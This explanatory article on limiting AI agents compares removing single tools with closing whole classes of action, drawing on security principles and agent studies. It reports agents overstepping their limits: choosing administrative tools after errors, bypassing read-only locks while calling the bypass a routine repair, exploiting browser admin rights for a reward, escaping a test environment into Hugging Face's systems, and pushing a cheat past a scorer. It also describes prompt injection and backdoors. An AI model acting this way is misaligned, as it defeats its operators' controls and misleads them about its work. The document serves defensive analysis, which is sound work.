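# Restricting AI agents by removing single tools or by closing whole classes of action

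## Tools, effects and the two ways to restrict an agent

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it call tools repeatedly to finish a task. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that sends an email, reads a file, or runs a command in a shell (a text interface for operating a computer). People who run agents often want to prevent a particular outcome, and the obvious way is to remove the tool that produces it. This works only if the agent can't produce the same outcome with its remaining tools.

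Suppose a small company runs an assistant that sorts its mail and drafts replies. The assistant can read the mailbox, send messages, browse the web and run shell commands. After it sends a half-finished price quote to the wrong client, the company removes the send tool. The assistant can still send messages from a webmail page in the browser. It can also use the shell to run a program that sends a message through a mail server or posts the text to a website.

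The company wants to prevent an *effect*, a change in the world, however it comes about. Each way of producing the effect is a *route*, and the send tool was one of several. A *channel class* is all the routes of one kind. The most important class in this example is probably *egress*, the network traffic that leaves the agent's environment, since the webmail page, the mail program and the web form all depend on it. The browser and the shell are *general-purpose tools*, which can produce so many different effects that an administrator can learn very little from their names.

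The company used a *narrow restriction*, which removes one tool, command, credential or permission and may leave other routes open. The alternative is a *class closure*, which puts a rule on the whole channel class and lists the exceptions, for instance no outbound traffic except to the company's calendar server. The closure has greater drawbacks, because the assistant also loses the ability to look up a client's address on the web, and somebody has to think about each exception. But it also covers routes nobody thought of. The value of that coverage depends largely on *substitution*, the agent's use of another route after one has closed.

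How much removing one tool achieves also depends on which effect the company wants to prevent. If it wants to stop messages from going out under its own address, it can revoke every login with permission to send from that mailbox and leave the browser and shell in place, because every route to sending such a message needs one of those logins. If it wants to keep client details from reaching outsiders, removing the send tool achieves very little, because almost any web request can carry them out. For an assistant with just two tools, one that reads mail and one that sends it, removing the second effectively closes the whole class of action.

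*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) list of risks to language-model applications, describes a very similar assistant. It advises that an extension for summarising mail may only need to read messages, and so should have no functions for sending or deleting them. It also recommends avoiding, where possible, open-ended extensions such as a shell or a function that fetches any web address. The first recommendation depends on the second, because a read-only mail tool gives much weaker protection if the agent also has a shell.

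### From a tool call to an action

A language model produces text, and another program has to turn that text into an action. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own" and describes the usual sequence. The program sends the model the user's request with a list of tools and the form of input each one takes. The model replies with a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The program runs the operation and sends back the result as part of the conversation, and the model may then request another call. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

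So there is a gap between the request and the action, and a restriction can sit before it, inside it or after it.

The earliest place to set a restriction is the model's instructions, where the company might write "do not send email". Anthropic states in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program permits. They may still be worth writing, because an agent that follows them never attempts what the other limits would block.

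In Claude Code, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's view, so the model cannot call it. The rule does not restrict other tools. Anthropic warns in the same documentation that restricting the web-fetching tool does not prevent network access while the shell remains, which is the same problem as in the email example. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments, and that its range of action then grows without anybody deploying new code. They recommend a fresh approval whenever somebody adds a tool.

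A check on each call leaves the tool in place and inspects the request before anything runs. The program can then allow the call, refuse it or ask a person. This suits tools whose arguments state the effect plainly. A send tool, for example, has a recipient field, so a rule can permit messages to colleagues and refuse all others. Ordinary access permissions are too coarse for that, as Surapani and colleagues note, since a permission to send email does not specify the recipient or the task. The check is less reliable for a shell, because the argument is itself a program and it is hard to tell from a program's text what it will do.

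Some tools, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers. The customer's program usually sees a call to one of these tools only after it has finished, so a check in the customer's own code comes too late to block it. The customer can instead control whether to enable the tool and with what settings.

According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the operating system, which sits below the program, can restrict every shell command and any process it starts to a fixed set of files and network domains. This limit, called a sandbox, takes effect when a process tries to open a file or a connection, so the wording of the command matters much less.

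The last place is the network, where a gateway can drop traffic from the environment regardless of which program sent it. A send tool that runs on a server outside that environment would need its own rule. Even a thorough rule on outbound traffic may leave covert channels, which pass information through something not meant to carry it.

The lower limits depend less on which tool the model picked, so a class closure is usually placed there. They also have less information about each action. A check on the send tool can distinguish a client from a colleague, while a network gateway may detect only that some process is trying to reach a mail server. A rule such as "reply only to people who wrote first" therefore has to be enforced at a higher level.

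### Accidents, hijacked agents and unintended means

The company in the example was reacting to an accident. The model picked the wrong recipient, but it might as easily have misread a date or deleted the wrong folder. Nothing was steering it towards that result, so once the tool is gone, the agent has no particular reason to look for another way to reach the wrong client. If its job is to send mail, though, it may well look for another way to do that and make the same mistake again.

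Prompt injection is a different problem, in which text an agent reads hijacks it into following an outsider's instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line telling it to approve the application. He explains that this works because a model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with nothing to enforce a boundary between the two. He concludes that the fault may never have a complete fix. When a model can call tools, designers should therefore assume that a successful injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to those tools.

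An email assistant is vulnerable because strangers can write to the inbox it has permission to read. Surapani and colleagues describe data theft in this setting as a combination of permitted reading and a tool that transmits, neither of which has to look improper by itself. Since the outsider chooses the effect, they can also suggest a second way to achieve it in case the first fails.

The remaining source of harm is an agent that pursues its assigned task by means nobody intended. Say the company asks the assistant to get a client's answer by Friday. The assistant has no send tool, so it logs into webmail through the browser. No outsider is involved and, in a sense, nothing has malfunctioned. The task itself creates the pressure to find a substitute for the missing tool, because it requires sending a message and the browser provides a way to do so.

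*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, draws a similar line between attacks such as prompt injection and the risk that an uncompromised model games its specification by meeting the letter of a goal but not its purpose. NIST also lists models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted deliberately. For someone choosing a restriction, a backdoored agent is close to a hijacked one, since in both cases an outsider has picked the goal. The request covers only agents that can affect "external state", which NIST defines as persistent changes outside the agent system. That is close to "effect" as used above, provided it includes disclosure, which cannot be undone once an outsider has read the client list.

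Existing incident rules handle the hijacking case better than the other two. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an overview of the replies to NIST, both Anthropic and Microsoft objected that current federal incident definitions do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm. Nobody breaks in when the agent has an accident or when the assistant finds its way to webmail. Logs may not show which of the three cases sent a message to the wrong address, and the company might restrict the agent quite differently depending on which it was.

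### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Most of the relevant ideas come from computer security and predate language models by decades. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST that the old security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

The oldest of these is *least privilege*, the principle that a program should hold only the authority its job needs. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer wrote that unnecessary connections between the parts of a system should be made impossible, not just removed, because an auditor then has fewer things to inspect. In the core of the Multics operating system, for example, an ordinary program could reach only the variables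 it declared, but a program that used pointers (variables that hold a memory address) could reach any data in the core. To certify one component, an auditor therefore had to read every core program that used pointers, and the auditor of an agent with a shell is in much the same position.

Saltzer found no case in which least privilege seriously conflicted with a system's purpose, and he attributed most violations to short-term convenience. That position is harder to defend for agents. Surapani and colleagues observe that an agent does not know in advance which tools a task will require, so its operator can't easily specify the minimum set it needs.

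*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes least privilege in a list of design principles. Two others on the list bear directly on the choice between a narrow restriction and a class closure. One is *fail-safe defaults*, which means basing access on permission rather than exclusion. In current terms, it favours an allowlist, which permits only what it names, over a denylist, which blocks only what it names. If somebody forgets an entry in an allowlist, legitimate work stops and a user soon complains, whereas a missing entry in a denylist leaves a route open, and possibly nobody notices until something goes out through it.

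*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. OWASP applies this to agents by asking for a policy check on every request that a tool makes to another system. The company with the email assistant doesn't meet this standard even if it restores the send tool with a careful check on recipients, because messages sent through the browser bypass that check. A complete check has to be at a point that every route passes through.

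The other old idea comes from an accident at a commercial timesharing business in the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code. The operators kept it in a system directory and gave it permission to write there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

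Hardy rejects each of the narrow repairs. Barring the compiler from writing to the billing file would leave other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and barring it from the whole directory would block users who had a legitimate reason to write there. The operating system's rules for opening a file also kept growing, as new permissions created holes in programs that had been secure and new restrictions broke programs that had worked. The last version Hardy wrote down needed fourteen logical operators. In his account, the underlying fault that made the compiler a "confused deputy" was that it drew authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using.

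Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves the holder may have access to the object it names. The user would give the compiler a capability that both identifies the output file and permits writing to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides that shares Hardy's title, applies this to modern systems. A launcher program opens the debugging file under its own limited authority and passes the open file to the compiler, so the compiler never has to look up a name.

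An assistant that reads strangers' mail with its owner's authority is a deputy of this sort, and David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Capabilities would help here, though less than they helped the compiler. A mail system could issue the assistant a token that only allows replies to one person in one conversation, and injected text could not make that token work for another address. But the compiler's programmers decided in advance which token served which purpose, while an agent's model decides after reading text from everybody, so an injection can still make the agent misuse any token it holds. David C points to a rule that addresses this more directly, from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under that rule, an assistant would have no access to privileged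 tools while it reads mail from strangers.

"Capability" has a second meaning that causes confusion in this debate. In AI research it means what a model is able to do, as when NIST asks how risks vary with "model capability". Surapani and colleagues use the word both ways in one paper. Somebody who proposes to "remove a capability" from an agent could mean either. Revoking a token removes permission to use one thing but leaves the model's skill unchanged. Skill and permission also interact, because a more able model with the same tools and tokens may find a route through the shell that its predecessor missed.

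## Estimating whether removing one route lowers the risk

The benefit of removing a tool depends on how much of the harm came through it and how much of that harm will shift to other routes. A rough calculation with these two quantities is usually enough to tell a large benefit from a negligible one. The figures for the email company and its assistant are invented, so only the method applies to real cases.

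### Accidents

Suppose the assistant sends 100 messages a year to the wrong person, 90 of them through the send tool. If the company removes the tool and nothing replaces it, 10 of these errors remain, a cut of 90%. But if 80% of the blocked uses move to other routes and the assistant makes the same mistakes there, 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82 errors remain, a cut of only 18%.

If *a* is the share of the harm that goes through the removed route, and *s* is the share of blocked uses that move to another route, the harm falls by a fraction *a*(1 − *s*), which in this case is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The company can usually estimate *a* from its incident records. It knows much less about *s*, because the assistant had little reason to use the webmail page while the send tool worked. The only good way to estimate *s* is to block the route in a test and count how often the agent switches to another route.

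The formula assumes that a substituted use does as much harm as the original, but it may do more. An assistant that sends one message at a time through a tool might, without the tool, write a shell script that mails the whole client list. If a substituted use does *r* times as much harm on average, the reduction becomes *a*(1 − *rs*), which is negative when *rs* is greater than 1. At *s* = 0.8, removing the send tool would leave the company worse off if substituted uses did, on average, more than 1.25 times as much harm as the original ones.

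Airport security is a real case of near-complete substitution. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention practices, summarises a review of five studies of the metal detectors and passenger screening that airports introduced in the early 1970s. Hijackings fell by about 6 per unit of time, while other attacks, such as bombings and assassinations, rose by about 6.8. The combined effect was not statistically significant. These figures suggest an *s* of around 1, although hijackings and bombings don't do equal harm, and most of the data came from 1968 to 1988.

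Some routes are complements, so closing one also reduces the use of another, and *s* is negative. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, found that some kinds of attack were substitutes while others were complements, which tended to rise and fall together. Removing the assistant's access to the client list may have this complementary effect, because the assistant would have fewer details to leak by any route.

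### An agent that searches for a way

A hijacked agent, or one under pressure to finish a task, may try several routes in turn, so the risk is the chance that at least one of them works. Suppose the agent finds each of five independent routes with probability 0.3. The chance that it misses all five is 0.7^5 = 0.17, so it succeeds with probability 0.83. Removing one route lowers the chance of success to 1 − 0.7^4 = 0.76.

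| Routes left | Chance of success | Fall from removing the latest route |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Each removal lowers the risk more than the one before, and the last lowers it about four times as much as the first. Closing the whole class removes all five tools at once, but an administrator who removes them one at a time and measures the result might well conclude after two that the work is pointless, and stop just before the larger reductions.

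Removing one route can lower the risk much more if that route is easier to find than the others. Suppose the agent finds one obvious route with probability 0.8 and each of four obscure ones with probability 0.05. Its chance of success starts at 1 − 0.2 × 0.95^4 = 0.84, nearly the same as before. Removing the obvious route lowers it to 0.19, so the narrow restriction removes most of the risk, at least until the company upgrades to a more able model. If the new model finds each obscure route with probability 0.3, the chance rises back to 0.76 with the same tools.

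Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated prompt injection against an agent with 12 tools. With no defence, a single attempt succeeded 63% of the time, and an allowlist of tools reduced that to 53%. Against a persistent attacker with up to 25 attempts, the allowlist reduced success from 100% to 85%. A stricter monitor, which tied each permission to the user's task and restricted where confidential data could go, reduced success to 4% for a single attempt and 8% for the persistent attacker.

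Those percentages rest on assumptions about how readily the model obeys an injection, so they are not estimates for any real agent. Aljumaily and colleagues also report a result that doesn't depend on those assumptions. They ran 33 harmful variations of a tool call through each monitor's actual code. The tool allowlist would have admitted 27 of them, and the stricter monitor would have admitted 1. Most of the harmful calls used tools that the agent was allowed to have.

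### Repeated runs

Now suppose the company closes the whole class of outbound traffic except for its calendar server. In any one run, meaning one complete attempt at a task, the probability that client details leak through this exception is 0.05, much lower than 0.76. But an assistant that sorts mail might easily do 20 runs in a day, and over 20 independent runs the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64. To keep the total for 20 runs at 0.05, the exception could fail in only about one run in 390.

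Closing the whole class is still the better choice, because with four open routes and 20 tries a leak would be practically certain. But the remaining 5% risk applies to each run, so it is small only for somebody who runs the agent once.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which is often false. The 5% may express the company's uncertainty about whether the calendar server has a flaw. In that case, either every run can leak through the flaw or none can, so the chance of at least one leak is 0.05 whether the agent runs once or 20 times. The average number of leaks is the same as it would be with independent runs, but all of them occur in the case where the flaw exists.

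In attack tests published by Anthropic, successes were concentrated in scenarios with a weakness that the attacker could exploit repeatedly. The system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on tests of that model, describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at prompt injection in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, about 7% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, but it did so in only 23. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would have produced at least one success in 27 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in 13.

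*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains this pattern mathematically, using maths problems and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safety training. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the independence formula predicts. The average of that chance over many problems can shrink far more slowly, because a few problems have such a low success rate that they take a very large number of attempts. Anyone estimating the risk should therefore apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results, because putting the average success rate into the formula overstates the risk.

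When attempts build on earlier ones, the error runs in the other direction, and assuming independence underestimates the risk. One run may leave a note that a later run reads, or an outsider may revise the injected text after each failure. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports a test of the second case on 1,024 web tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task and revisions based on what the agent did. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks and the revised ones on 65%. If the 64 attempts had been independent, each with the original success rate, they would have succeeded on 27% of tasks.

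For Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the original injections succeeded on 2.05% of tasks. The formula therefore predicted 73% for the attacker, who reached only 31%. The prediction was far too high for this model and far too low for the other, and it would have ranked the two in the wrong order. The simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues shows a similar problem. A careless and a careful version of a check on tool arguments each let through 15% of single attempts, but against the persistent attacker the careless version let through 85% and the careful one 31%.

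Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also make detection more likely, and that real attackers rarely get hundreds of attempts at a known target. Suppose each of the assistant's runs leaks with probability 0.05, sets off an alarm with probability 0.2, and otherwise does neither. If the company stops the assistant at the first alarm, the chance that a leak comes first is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 0.2, even with no limit on the number of runs. This calculation holds only if somebody acts on the alarm before the next run starts.

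### Drawing the routes as a graph

All of these calculations need a list of routes, and a good way to make one is to draw a diagram. The agent goes on the left, the effect on the right, and the tools, accounts and services between them, with an arrow wherever one thing gives access to the next. *X-AgentRed* (2026), which describes a method for attacking personal agents in tests, draws an arrow between two tools when the effect of one can satisfy a precondition of the other. Tools can then be checked in pairs, so nobody has to imagine every long sequence in advance. An arrow means only that the step may be possible, since it may also need a permission or information that the agent lacks.

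Security analysts have used such drawings for decades. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing define an attack graph as a compact representation of all the paths by which an intruder can reach the goal. A *cut* is a set of links whose removal leaves no path to the goal.

For client details reaching an outsider, the email assistant's graph might have these paths:

```
agent → send tool → network gateway → outsider
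agent → browser   → network gateway → outsider
agent → shell     → network gateway → outsider
```

Removing the link from the agent to the send tool leaves two complete paths, so it does not affect reachability. To block every path, the company could either cut all three links on the left or close just the gateway, the node that all the paths share.

Suppose the company then learns that the send tool runs on a supplier's server, outside the environment that the gateway controls. The first path becomes `agent → send tool → outsider`, so closing the gateway is no longer a cut. The company now has to close the gateway and also remove the send tool, even though removing that tool achieved nothing by itself.

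*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) works through a larger example, a hidden compromise that ends in destruction across many machines. One reliable authorization gate outside the model would cut every path. A defender who can't guarantee that gate, or a block at another step that all the paths share, needs two or three separate controls that together cut every path, and all of them must hold. According to the paper, its expressions record which conditions an attack needs and are not products of probabilities. Multiplying the likelihoods together would again assume that the conditions are independent.

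In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined three coding agents in this way: OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of credentials, and worked out which ones each agent could bring about in each of its modes. OpenCode's planning mode blocks its ordinary file-editing tool but keeps the shell, and the agent could reach the same 537 outcomes in this mode as in its normal mode. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes access to the shell, and the number of outcomes it could reach fell from 552 to 76.

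These counts measure what is possible, so they are useful for judging the risk from an agent that searches for a way around a restriction, but much less so for judging the risk of accidents. OpenCode's planning mode could still prevent many careless edits, because an agent told to plan may never think of editing a file through the shell. The counts are also lower bounds, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because any missed route would add to what an agent can reach. A whiteboard drawing of the routes can miss some too, so it is better evidence that a path is open than that every path is closed.

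The smallest cut is sometimes impossible to make. For instance, the company can't sever the link between reading a message and being influenced by it, because both happen inside the model. *PACE* (2026), an enforcement scheme, computes a cut for each call an agent proposes. It selects the lowest-weight link from those the surrounding software can sever, and blocks the call if it finds none.

Finding the smallest set of measures is also hard in large systems. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing describe the problem as NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, and they use approximate answers instead. For a single assistant with a dozen tools, a person can usually find the shared nodes by eye.

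### When a narrow restriction helps

The clearest case is an effect with no substitute route, where *s* is zero and, in graph terms, the removed tool is a cut by itself. Gemini's planning mode comes fairly close to this for most of the outcomes on the list because so many of them depended on the shell, a general-purpose tool whose removal can do more than removing ten specialised ones.

A narrow restriction can also help when the remaining routes are slower or easier to detect. Suppose the company removes a quiet route, and the only one left leaks just as often but sets off an alarm in 60% of runs. This lowers the chance of a leak before the alarm from 0.2 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.6) = 0.08. Delay helps less, because an agent can try another command in a few seconds unless the program limits its time or number of steps.

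Removing one tool also works well when the harm is mostly accidental, because the accident can happen by another route only if the task leads the assistant to use that route. An assistant that no longer needs to delete anything will probably not look for another way to delete things.

Research on crimes such as burglary and shoplifting suggests that partial closure can work, contrary to the argument that whoever is blocked will go around it. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, describes a review of 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects, which contained 572 checks for displaced crime. Researchers found some displacement in 26% of the checks. In 27%, they found that the benefit had spread to places or offences the project had not targeted. When crime did move to a nearby area, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction the project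 had achieved.

The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, so it can't be used as a value for *s*. The Center also concedes that the research may undercount displacement, since some offenders move to places or crimes for which nobody has data. Still, the evidence refutes the claim as a general rule. One reason for the differences is that opportunists tend to give up when a crime becomes harder, while career criminals are more likely to look for another target or learn a new method.

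A casual shoplifter won't cross town to steal from another supermarket, but an agent's next tool is only one call away, and its task gives it a reason to keep trying. Removing one route therefore does little to lower the risk from a hijacked agent that has a shell and an open network. It does lower the risk when an agent is prone to accidents and has few other tools. In that case, waiting until the whole class of action can be closed means accepting accidents that a small change would have prevented.

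The opposite claim, that removing any tool lowers the risk, often comes from counting tools. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) defines an agent's attack surface at each step as the number of risky tools it can see. A plain count treats a funds transfer and a calendar change as equally serious, so the paper adds a weighted version in which an irreversible high-risk tool counts four times as much as a reversible medium-risk one. The paper also measures how often the agent fails a task because it never saw a tool it legitimately needed.

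Weighting the tools doesn't account for substitution. Either version of the measure improves whenever a risky tool is removed, even if every harmful outcome is still possible, as it was in OpenCode's planning mode. If the email company removed the send tool, its count of risky tools would fall from three to two, but the assistant would then have to send mail through the browser or a shell script. The company would lose the recipient field, the only place where a simple check could have caught the wrong address.

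## What agents do when a route is blocked

In the calculations above, the hardest number to guess is *s*, the share of blocked uses that move to another route. Several groups ran relevant tests in 2026 and recorded two behaviours. An agent may pick another tool from the list its operator provided, or it may search for a route that nobody offered. Editing the list can stop the first behaviour but does little about the second.

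### Picking a more powerful tool from the list

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied the first behaviour in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has a task and six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher privileges, such as administrator access. Any of the six can complete the task alone. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error and a second call succeeds, while the higher-privilege tools always work the first time. In one scenario, an agent running on the small model Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool returned an error with a request to try again, but the agent switched straight to an administrative tool that skipped every enrolment check.

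The main measure is the share of scenarios in which an agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. For most models, the rate was highest with tools that gave them administrator authority or bypassed a safety check, and lowest with tools that extended an action to more people or systems. Qwen3-8B's rates were 87% for bypassing a check and 37% for extending an action.

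Failures accounted for much of this. GPT-5.2 began with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios in October and measured the effect of failure directly on three small models. When every tool worked on the first call, Qwen3-30B-A3B used a powerful one in 6.1% of scenarios. With the temporary errors, it used one too early in 63.4%. The smaller Qwen3-8B showed a similar jump, but Llama-3.1-8B showed none. Records from before a removal may therefore be a poor basis for estimating *s*.

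Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce early use of powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but such use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This is understandable, because a request to enroll a student is harmless and gives the model no reason to refuse.

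They then tried two remedies aimed at the behaviour itself. The first was an instruction to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry at the same privilege level before going higher. It lowered the rate, but by less once ordinary tools had failed. The second was training on 1,994 worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing with ordinary tools and penalised early use of powerful ones. The rate was then 39.71% for Qwen3-4B, 27.02% for Qwen3-8B and 18.93% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length before it acts. The models kept at least 95% of their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool selection.

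The training result may not apply when a route is closed permanently. In both training and the test, an ordinary tool failed once and then worked. A model could do well just by learning that the second attempt succeeds, which wouldn't help if the tool were gone for good.

### Showing the agent what each tool can do

Parkinson and colleagues also found a gap in the main measure. It doesn't count an agent as doing anything wrong if the agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. They therefore report how often an agent chooses a powerful tool first, how often it uses one before trying all the ordinary ones, and how often it uses one at any point in the five turns allowed. For the model Kimi K2.5, with no special instructions, the rates were 2.6%, 18.0% and 87.3%. The last figure is the closest to *s*, because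 a company that closes a route cares whether the agent ends up on a worse one, however many others it tries first.

Their own remedy was to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. They added a note to every tool description giving the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The control was a note of the same format and length that gave the tool's typical response time. The results below are for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that gained most, as percentages of the 544 scenarios.

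| What the agent saw | Powerful tool first | Before trying all ordinary tools | At any point | Task completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 3.3 | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 |
| Response times (control) | 4.8 | 42.5 | 78.7 | 19.5 |
| Privilege notes | 2.2 | 19.1 | 73.0 | 21.5 |
| Least-privilege instruction | 0.9 | 9.9 | 53.5 | 39.5 |
| Notes and instruction | 0.4 | 2.9 | 39.3 | 51.1 |

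The privilege notes halved early use of powerful tools but hardly changed their overall use, so they mostly delayed it. The instruction, the same one Yang and colleagues used, had a considerably larger effect. Combining the notes and the instruction worked best on this model, and it raised the share of tasks completed safely on seven of the eight models compared with no signal. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist.

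Response times served as a control because any extra text might have made the models more careful. They did not significantly reduce early use on any of the eight models, and on DeepSeek-v3.2 early use rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, the notes kept most of their effect on the two small Qwen models, although that test covered only 100 scenarios.

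Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently from the other models. It used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of scenarios with no extra signal, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, then stopped and reported the problem. The study counts this as failing the task, but an operator who had closed those routes on purpose would welcome it.

In both studies the obstacle was an outage, and the operator had authorised all six tools. An agent that reads "service unavailable" has some reason to think the administrative tool is an acceptable alternative. The simplest remedy here is a narrow restriction that removes the three administrative tools, since the ordinary ones are enough for every task.

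### Searching for a route nobody offered

The second behaviour is harder to test in a simulation with six tools. The most detailed account of it comes from a technical report OpenAI published in August 2026, after agents in one of its security tests escaped their environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that they had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. This was most common when internet access or the tools they expected were missing or not working properly. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a local social media site with a particular "updated" time, but the interface had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser ran with full administrative rights, used them to take control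 of the machine, and changed the time. It received a reward for this, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks but concedes that, at the scale of its training runs, it can't ensure that every problem is solvable in the intended way.

The same pressure appeared in the security test, which asks a model to develop a working attack on a known software flaw. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but that makes little difference to an agent attempting them.

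Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer also used the message board more often. Harder tasks keep an agent working for longer, so this finding may partly overlap with the one about unsolved tasks. A higher limit on effort gives an agent that has run out of legitimate ideas more time to find illegitimate ones.

Impossible tasks may explain why the agents started looking for a cheat, but they kept going long after they had a way to produce an answer. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary with the same title that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

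In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the system prompt and harness (the program around the model) from one of its products. OpenAI identifies the product as ChatGPT in one passage of the report and Codex in another. Because the prompt and harness were changed together, it is unclear which of them mattered. OpenAI also reports only the ratio, not the absolute rates, so the remaining risk over many runs is unknown.

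Neither these findings nor the tool-choice studies can be used to estimate what the other measures. Yang and colleagues gave every agent a sufficient tool and a complete list of alternatives, so a model with a low score may still explore when nothing on the list works. OpenAI's evidence comes mostly from an internal research model that it never meant to release, running without the usual safeguards and with far more reasoning than customers get. This evidence shows that agents can find routes they weren't offered and that training can reward them for it. It doesn't show how often an ordinary assistant would do so, or whether these models would choose an administrative tool when an ordinary one was sufficient.

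In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions, using a second language model to play the user and supply the tool results. The agent needed to edit one file, but the edit failed because the file was read-only. Nobody had offered a way around the restriction, but the agent had a shell. GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got around it, or tried to, in 87% to 94% of runs. In one run, Terra correctly identified a second protection on the file, removed it, and described each step as a routine repair.

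Other agents mostly stopped. In tests reported in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents behind an enforced gate tried to cross it in 5 of 90 runs. OpenCode running a DeepSeek model made all five attempts, and the gate blocked them. Some older agents were bad at finding alternatives, so their failure to get around a block does not show restraint. *SCOPE* (2025) describes a system built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that used up its retries on a blocked website more than 180 times without trying another source. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which gave models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the stronger models generally cheated more.

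So *s* can be close to zero or close to one, depending on the model, the task and the kind of obstacle, and a figure measured on one model may not hold for another.

### Explaining why the route is closed

Many of the agents in the locked-file test may have thought the lock was a fault. Lim and Neo checked this by repeating the 100 sessions with a rule in the project's instruction file that forbade editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer bypassed the lock in any run. Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 runs, and in one of them it acknowledged the rule and concluded, "I need to work around it."

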